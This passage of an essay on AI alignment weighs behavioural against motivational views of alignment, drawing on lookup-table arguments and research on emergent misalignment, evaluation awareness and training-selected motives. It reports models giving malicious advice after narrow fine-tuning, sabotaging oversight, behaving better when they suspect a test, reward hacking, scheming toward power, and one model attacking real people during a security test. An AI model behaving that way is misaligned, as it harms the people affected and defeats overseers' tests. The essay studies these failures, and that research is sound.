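Aaronson also describes a common reply to John Searle, a philosopher who argued that a program could pass the Turing Test without understanding anything. According to this reply, people agree with Searle because they picture something like a giant lookup table, which could never exist. If they pictured a compact, efficient program instead, they would need to explain its compactness, and the explanation would involve representations of abstract concepts and the ability to learn and reason. This suggests that efficiency might determine which of two programs with identical behavior has a mind. Aaronson admits that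 the idea flatters his field but takes no position on it.

By the same reasoning, a compact system that always acts rightly must plausibly represent what people want. But it could do so without wanting the same things. A con artist needs to know what the victim wants, and a system that perfectly faked good goals could be as compact as the ideal agent. A well-behaved system's compactness is therefore good evidence that it isn't a table, but much weaker evidence that its goals are good.

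### Ruling out a table by its length

Harwood makes part of this argument precise by calculating the shortest possible lookup table. Let *N* be the total number of entries in the table, counting inputs and outputs separately, and let *n*ᵢ be the number of times that string *i* appears among them. The programmer can save space by replacing each string with a code. If the code for string *i* is *ℓ*ᵢ bits long, the table's total length is

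*L* = Σ *n*ᵢ *ℓ*ᵢ.

The codes can't all be very short, because the program has to be able to tell where one ends and the next begins. The Kraft–McMillan inequality, a result in information theory, says that this is possible only if

Σ 2^(−*ℓ*ᵢ) ≤ 1.

If the sum is below 1, the programmer can still shorten some codes, so the minimum occurs where the sum equals 1. (This treats lengths as if they didn't have to be whole numbers, which can only make the minimum smaller.) Harwood then uses Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for minimizing one quantity while keeping another fixed. The method requires that, for some constant *λ* and every string *i*,

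*n*ᵢ = *λ* ln 2 · 2^(−*ℓ*ᵢ).

Adding these equations together gives *N* = *λ* ln 2, because the *n*ᵢ add up to *N* and the powers of 2 add up to 1. So 2^(−*ℓ*ᵢ) = *n*ᵢ/*N*, which means that the best length for each code is log₂(*N*/*n*ᵢ). Common strings get short codes and rare ones get long codes. The shortest possible table therefore has length

*L* = Σ *n*ᵢ log₂(*N*/*n*ᵢ).

If the table has *m* input-output pairs and no string appears twice, then *N* = 2*m* and every *n*ᵢ is 1, so the length is 2*m* log₂(2*m*). For *m* = 1,000, this is about 21,900 bits, not counting the program that searches the table.

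A program that calculates its answers stays the same length however many inputs are tested. So if a 20,000-bit program gives the right answers to 1,000 inputs, and storing those answers would take more than 20,000 bits, the program can't be a lookup table. Harwood recommends testing inputs that should have different outputs, because a table can store repeated outputs in less space. He also notes that a program that passes may be calculating some other function that agrees with the expected one on those inputs, and that a program long enough to store the answers may or may not be a table.

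The household robot's table contains only three different actions, so its minimum length is lower, about 19,050 bits for all 1,364 rows. But this limit applies only to tables that store their inputs. If the builder lists the actions in a fixed order and the program calculates each action's position from the input history, the table needs only the actions, which take about 2,162 bits. An inspector who used the 19,050-bit limit would wrongly conclude that the robot had no list of stored actions. The shorter list still grows with every row, so a lower limit would work for a large enough number of varied inputs.

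In the comments, a reader asked why it matters whether a program calculates a function or looks up its values, since calculating is a very good way to compress the table. Harwood conceded that if two programs agree on "literally every conceivable input", the difference between them is not very interesting. But a finite table must be at least about as large as the number of inputs to cover them all. People and language models can receive far more inputs than they could store, and he argued that in such cases a table will sooner or later give a different answer from a program that calculates the function.

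This concession is close to the behavioral view. The person making it wants to know a program's structure in order to predict its behavior, and loses interest in the structure once the behavior is certain. The concession is not an argument against the motivational view that structure matters for another reason.

Alex Altair, who led a team that included Harwood, uses length in a more ambitious way. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* asks when behaving like an agent implies having an agent's structure, which is also the subject of Garrabrant's conjecture. Altair describes that structure much as Garrabrant does. The idea is to run every possible policy in many environments and keep those that perform well. For any policy that passes, however, there could be a table that does the same thing. Altair suggests two ways to remove the tables:

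- One can limit how long a policy's description may be, since a table's description grows exponentially with time. The limit must still be generous enough to admit at least one real agent.
- One can require policies to keep performing well in a larger set of environments, where a given finite table may lack the rows it needs.

Altair hopes to prove that narrowing the set of policies to those that run for longer, perform better and have shorter descriptions must leave policies with more of an agent's structure, though a disproof would be equally exciting to him. The claim is not yet a conjecture, because the post leaves many of the central terms undefined, including the measure of that structure.

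A policy can be short without being an agent. One of Altair's examples is a policy that solves every loop-free maze by always following the left wall. It is one short rule, with no model of the maze or plan for getting out. Removing the tables may therefore leave simple rules as well as agents, unless the environments are varied enough that simple rules fail.

Altair's setup also assumes the narrower reading of "situation". The policy exchanges observations and actions with its environment, but the policy's mechanism is not part of that environment. Nothing in the environment can damage or edit the mechanism, so a theorem of this kind would not directly cover cases where that happens.

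### Definitions and practice

McDermott quotes two philosophers, Copeland and Proudfoot, who think the size of Block's table matters because of what Turing was claiming. If Turing meant to define thinking, his claim had to hold in all possible worlds, so a merely possible machine could refute it. But if he meant only that any machine that does well in his test in fact thinks, a table too large to exist is no objection. McDermott agrees that Turing wasn't offering a definition, but says he doesn't see what difference the possible worlds make.

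For alignment, there seems to be a real difference between testing a definition and testing a prediction. If someone defines being aligned as having the right goals, the aligned table is a fair test of that definition, since we can ask whether we would call such a machine aligned. The same is true of a definition in terms of behavior. But someone might instead predict that any AI system people can actually build will behave well across the real world's situations only if it has the right goals. The table can't refute that prediction, because it is impossible to build.

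Shieber makes a similar distinction about intelligence. Arguments like Block's show that it is logically possible for a machine to pass the Turing Test without meeting some further condition for intelligence, but the test could still reveal whether a machine meets that condition. If physics limits a memorizing machine to less than a minute of conversation, an hour of sensible replies is strong evidence that a machine isn't just looking them up.

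If a real AI system of limited size behaved well on enough varied inputs, that could likewise show that it is not an aligned table, since the table would be too large. The system could still have bad goals, which don't require a large system, or no goals at all, since simple rules sometimes work too, as they do in a maze. How often such rules work in systems that people actually train is an empirical question.

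## What internal goals add to predictions about real AI systems

In the thought experiment, we know what the aligned table would do after every input history. With a real language model, developers know this for only a tiny fraction of histories. One well-known test set, for example, has only 44 questions. Developers have to predict what the model would do after all the other histories, and knowing something about its internal states might help.

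If examining a model's internal states improves predictions of its behavior, those states have an epistemic role. This doesn't by itself show that goals have one, because much of what researchers can detect inside a model doesn't clearly represent an outcome.

### A bad habit that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new examples. After this training, the model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

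Training data other than insecure code can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with right and wrong answers, then trained separate copies of the model on the right answers and the wrong ones. They gave every copy 44 of Betley's test questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

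The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, unlike those trained on right answers. One copy, trained only on bad advice about cars, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ten ways to make money quickly.

Much smaller models show the same effect. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B at first gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

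If GPT-4o were a lookup table, this training would have changed 6,000 rows about code and left the row about making money unchanged. The model behaved more like the household agent that cared too much about finishing chores, in which one difference in goals changed 43 responses. Its answers about code and money must share some internal cause. Identifying that cause would let someone predict untested answers, which is what an epistemic role requires.

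However, OLMo's misalignment varied a great deal across the 44 questions, and it was usually highest on questions about safety and harm, which most resemble bad advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterward. Because that activity came before the training, it can't be a bad goal that the training produced. So internal states can help predict behavior without being goals.

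None of this counts against either view of the aligned table. A model that recommends bank robbery behaves badly, so it is misaligned under the behavioral view. It is also misaligned under the motivational view if bad goals cause the advice.

### Finding the shared cause

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network that learns to rewrite such a list as a sum of a few features, many of which correspond to something people can recognize, such as sarcasm. This one had 2.1 million features, and the search went like this:

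1. Run the 44 questions through the model before and after the bad fine-tuning, and pick the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most.
2. Steer the model with each feature. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer and *v* is the feature's direction, replace *h* with *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it.
3. Keep the ten features that most strongly cause misaligned answers in the original model, and check that suppressing them reduces misaligned answers in the fine-tuned ones. Throughout, limit *α* so that no more than 10% of answers become incoherent.

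Wang and colleagues call the most powerful of the ten a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In every subject they tried, the increase in its activation during fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports later steering experiments with the same two-way design in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

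Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Training it to give wrong answers would then strengthen the characters who give them, and those characters also do other bad things. An experiment with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini provides some support. When the researchers rewarded it for wrong answers, it sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. The reward was only a score, which carries far less information than 6,000 written answers, so the model probably already had some representation of such a character.

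The most important results for prediction are those where the feature revealed something the 44 questions missed. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad answers. The tests didn't detect misalignment until 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. But the toxic persona feature was clearly more active at 5%, when the models still scored 0% for misalignment. This gives early warning that more bad data would cause misalignment, although it doesn't show whether the 5% models would already misbehave on some other question.

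In a second case, which is closer to what a developer needs, the feature revealed a problem that the standard test missed. A model that the researchers had trained to cheat on real coding problems also scored 0% on the 44 questions, but the feature was more active in it. On other tests, this model was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Knowing how a model was trained can also help predict its behavior. Wang and colleagues briefly retrained a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They used secure code in one case and correct health advice in another. Either way, misaligned answers to the test questions almost disappeared, but the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code. Someone could not have learned this from the test scores alone, but might have guessed it from the training data.

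Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tried to locate the mechanism more precisely. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, respectively. They then ranked 368 attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another, by how far each pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. If each top five had been picked at random, the expected number of heads in all three would have been about 0.001. Some overlap is unsurprising because the copies started from the same model, but three heads out of five is a lot.

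Next they replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with what the original model would have produced there, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuned on | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

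The heads help cause the bad answers and are partly interchangeable between copies. Putting one copy's outputs at the three shared heads into another copy recovered, on average, 59% to 119% of the effect that the second copy's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. But the replacement experiment used only nine questions with 16 answers each, and a good deal of misalignment remained, especially in the medical copy.

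The toxic persona feature may not be a goal, because it seems to represent a kind of person rather than an outcome. Knowing that someone is spiteful lets us predict a lot about them, even if we don't know what they are after on a given day. The feature may work together with goals that nobody has isolated, or the model may produce the sort of thing a villain would say without aiming at anything. These experiments therefore give strong evidence that knowing a model's internal states helps predict its behavior, but weaker evidence that knowing its goals does.

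The models trained on 5% bad data gave good answers to every test question while a harmful feature was growing inside them. Many people would say that these models were already misaligned. A defender of the motivational view could agree because of the feature, and a defender of the behavioral view could agree if the models would answer some untested question badly. To separate the two views, we would need a model that has the feature and is known to behave rightly after every input, and no experiment can establish the second part. Haseeb and Tahir's intervention doesn't help either, because replacing the heads changes the model's internals and also improves its conduct.

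### Tests that the model recognizes

Predicting from a sample is hard even when the sample is random. Predicting from safety tests is harder because models can often detect that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Suppose the inspectors who check the household robot always wear a badge that the robot can see. Every history they test then contains the badge. The results apply to rows without a badge only if the robot behaves the same way with and without one, and no number of these tests can show whether it does.

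The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

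A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let *q* be the share of test runs in which a model thinks it may be in a test. Let *b*₁ be its rate of bad behavior in those runs and *b*₂ its rate in the others. The tests measure

*q b*₁ + (1 − *q*) *b*₂,

but if the model rarely suspects a test once people are using it, what matters to them is mostly *b*₂. Suppose evaluators see no bad behavior in 1,000 runs. If awareness makes no difference, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If it does make a difference and *q* is 0.96, only 40 of the runs say anything about *b*₂, and all the evaluators can conclude with the same confidence is that *b*₂ is below about 7%. Even this is optimistic, because a model may suspect a test without writing so, and the 40 runs may be unusual in other ways.

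A model's internal activations can distinguish tests from ordinary use even when its output doesn't mention a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier reading the activations of six models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on each model. The score is the chance that the classifier rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing would get 0.5. Models also do well when researchers ask them directly. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which the best of nine leading models scored 0.83, and 0.95 when the transcripts showed AI agents at work. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model on that benchmark still did worse than a simple human baseline.

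But a model can recognize a test without behaving differently because of it, and the evidence about behavior is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. The gap is the difference between how often a model complied with requests when it thought it was being observed and when it didn't. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behavior changes little when they remark on being tested. In contrast, *Xeno-Interpretability* describes experiments on covert misbehavior in which reasoning about being tested made models behave better, and removing that reasoning could make them behave worse.

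Some of the disagreement may come from real differences between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. Newer models may also differ from older ones. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task on which they tended to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%, but reduced Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. peralice calls the research very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison used one environment. The line might also have reduced cheating partly by reminding the models to behave.

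In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal states, and a judge scored how far the model's belief that it was being tested had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached the scoring threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This measure is stricter than AISI's, which counts every case in which the model considered that it might be in a test. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much the awareness changed the model's behavior or in which direction. Without that information, nobody knows how far to adjust the test results.

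Developers and evaluators take the problem seriously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model talked so often about being tested.

A model's awareness that it is being tested does no harm by itself; the effect depends on the model's goals. A model with the right goals would act the same way whether or not it suspected a test, as Anthropic asks Claude to do, but a model whose goal was to pass tests, or to get something available only after release, would act differently when it did not suspect one. Two models with the same test results and the same awareness can therefore behave differently once people use them, and knowing their goals would help to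 predict how each will behave.

A similar dispute has already happened. AISI found in July 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, during a security test, had tried to attack real people who weren't involved in the test. Newer models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models knew they were being evaluated. Both explanations fit the test results, but they suggest different behavior after release.

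Asking the model is not a reliable way to settle such questions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model claims in its reasoning that nothing is real. I think this is right. For predicting what a model will do, its stated beliefs and values are also a poor substitute for knowing what drives its actions.

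A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test is an ordinary pretender, with bad rows that the tests don't reach. Those rows make it misaligned on the behavioral view. Only a perfect pretender, which has no bad rows, would require us to choose between the behavioral and motivational views, and evaluation awareness gives no reason to think such systems exist.

### Different motives, same training

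*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is a blog post about which motivations training is likely to produce in an AI. It defines "cognitive patterns" as computations inside an AI that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards some actions and not others, strengthens the patterns behind the rewarded actions. So we should expect a trained AI to have patterns whose effects in training caused them to be selected. A motivation is a kind of pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to a particular result.

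The difficulty is that very different motivations can all do as well as possible in training:

| Motivation | What it aims at | Likely behavior after release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or something close to being selected | Keeps doing what gets selected in its new setting |
| Scheming | Some long-term outcome that being selected helps to achieve | Tries to gain power |
| Kludge | A mixture of narrower aims and habits that together earn full reward | Depends on the mixture, and may be much like training |

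A model with the intended motivation, such as following instructions, may not be among those that score highest in training. If the reward is flawed and a model sometimes earns it by ignoring its instructions, training discourages following them.

The post compares its method loosely to Bayesian inference. If *f*(*m*) measures how strongly training selects for motivation *m*, and P(*m*) is how likely *m* was to arise for other reasons, then the probability of ending up with *m* is proportional to P(*m*) × *f*(*m*). For two motivations with the same *f*, the odds after training are P(*m*₁)/P(*m*₂). Watching the model in training can't change these odds, so estimating them requires other arguments. Schemers may be more likely because many different long-term aims would lead to scheming. But they may be less likely because reasoning about the long term takes time that a fitness-seeker or a set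 of quick habits wouldn't need.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result had a similar form, but their rival explanations predicted the same behavior in every possible situation, while these motivations predict the same behavior only in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that motivations matter because their predictions differ outside training. Models often "reward hack", earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model that does this because it wants reward might find new and dangerous ways to get it as it becomes more capable, but a model that has just picked up some bad coding habits probably won't.

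This is a very clear case for the epistemic role, and it doesn't depend on finding internal goals. The first post presents motivations as a model of how an AI's outputs depend on its inputs, useful for predicting its decisions, without claiming that any internal mechanism is shaped like a motivation or a belief. Dennett could accept all of this. In this sense, a motivation is a short description that covers many rows, including rows nobody has checked.

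The model is mostly an argument about what to expect, so it is unclear how well its predictions work. Its author later stressed that it leaves out the AI's own reflection, which may be the main influence on the AI's motives. Motives could also keep changing after release as systems learn and exchange information.

The argument also doesn't show that motivations matter only as predictors. An infection predicts a fever, but that isn't the only reason the infection matters. Someone who holds the motivational view can use the behavioral selection model to predict what an AI will do and still think that its motivations determine whether it is aligned.

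### How table-like current models are

If a model were just a store of responses, there would be little point in looking for its motives. No language model is literally a lookup table with a row for every input, because by Harwood's reasoning such a table would be far too long. But some people think models resemble one in a looser sense.

The economist Tom Cunningham's draft *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* holds that language models can do exactly the tasks that are "sufficiently similar" to ones in their training data. Models have seen more than any person has, but generalize less well, so a task's rarity should predict their failures better than it predicts people's. Cunningham's example is "chmess", a version of chess with slightly altered rules. A chess player would be only somewhat worse at chmess than at chess, but a language model would be much worse, rather like Shah's tic-tac-toe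 table after the rules change.

A related proposal from March 2026 describes a language model as a vast collection of shallow circuits, which are small computations with few steps in sequence. The circuits share the same weights and can pass results to one another. On this account, the model recognizes the kind of problem it faces and applies a circuit that fits, much as one might look up a recipe. This would explain how models can be so capable without relentlessly pursuing goals. It might also make alignment easier, because safety training could weaken the bad circuits one group at a time. The author presents the proposal as speculative and acknowledges that long written reasoning complicates it by letting a model chain many steps together.

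Unlike the aligned table, which never has to generalize, a language model constantly receives inputs that match nothing in its training. On both accounts, its response to them depends on which stored patterns it applies. Emergent misalignment is hard to explain if surface similarity alone determines which patterns apply, since advice about brakes has little in common with a request for ways to make money. It is easier to explain if the circuits include something as general as a persona.

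There is also direct evidence of planning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, features for possible last words such as "rabbit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

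This looks like a small internal goal by the definition used so far, because a state inside the model represents an outcome, a line that ends in "rabbit", and helps cause the model to choose earlier words that bring it about. The aligned table has no such state. The goal lasts for only one line of verse, however, which is very different from a lasting concern for anyone's welfare. Still, the example shows that internal goals can help predict a model's next actions, since anyone who could read the feature would know how the line would end.

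In 2026, language models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. No training data could have contained the answers, so these results count against the simplest version of the lookup theory. Cunningham replies that models can do a rare task by breaking it into common ones. One of the draft's examples is a request to multiply 132 by 832 and name the capital of Bolivia. Hardly anyone has ever asked for that combination, but both parts are common requests.

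A new proof may also be a long series of familiar steps, but the theory then has to explain how the model finds the right combination among enormously many, almost none of which prove anything. That sounds more like search than lookup. The theory also needs a measure of similarity that someone can apply before seeing how the model does. Otherwise, "sufficiently similar" could come to mean "similar enough that the model succeeded", and no result could refute the theory.

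AISI's monitoring research is relevant to the shallow-circuit account. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best model tested could solve only problems that would take about six. If models could do only short computations without written reasoning, this much improvement would be surprising, although a larger stock of shortcuts might explain part of it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than they expected. As written reasoning reveals less about why a model acts, methods that examine its internal states become more valuable.

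Current models are most likely mixtures. Much of what they do may come from stored patterns and some of it from plans, with personas affecting both. This matches the kludge in the behavioral selection model better than a single goal or a table. The post argues that kludges become less likely with more varied training, because separate habits do badly in situations they weren't made for. If so, goals should become more useful for predicting models' behavior as training becomes more varied. If Cunningham is right, people will often learn more by asking what a model's training data contained than by asking what its goals are.

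Suppose researchers showed that a well-behaved model consisted almost entirely of stored patterns, with no goals that lasted longer than a line of verse. Someone who holds the motivational view would conclude that the model isn't aligned, while someone who holds the behavioral view would conclude that alignment doesn't require goals. Both could accept every measurement and still disagree, as they did about the lookup table.
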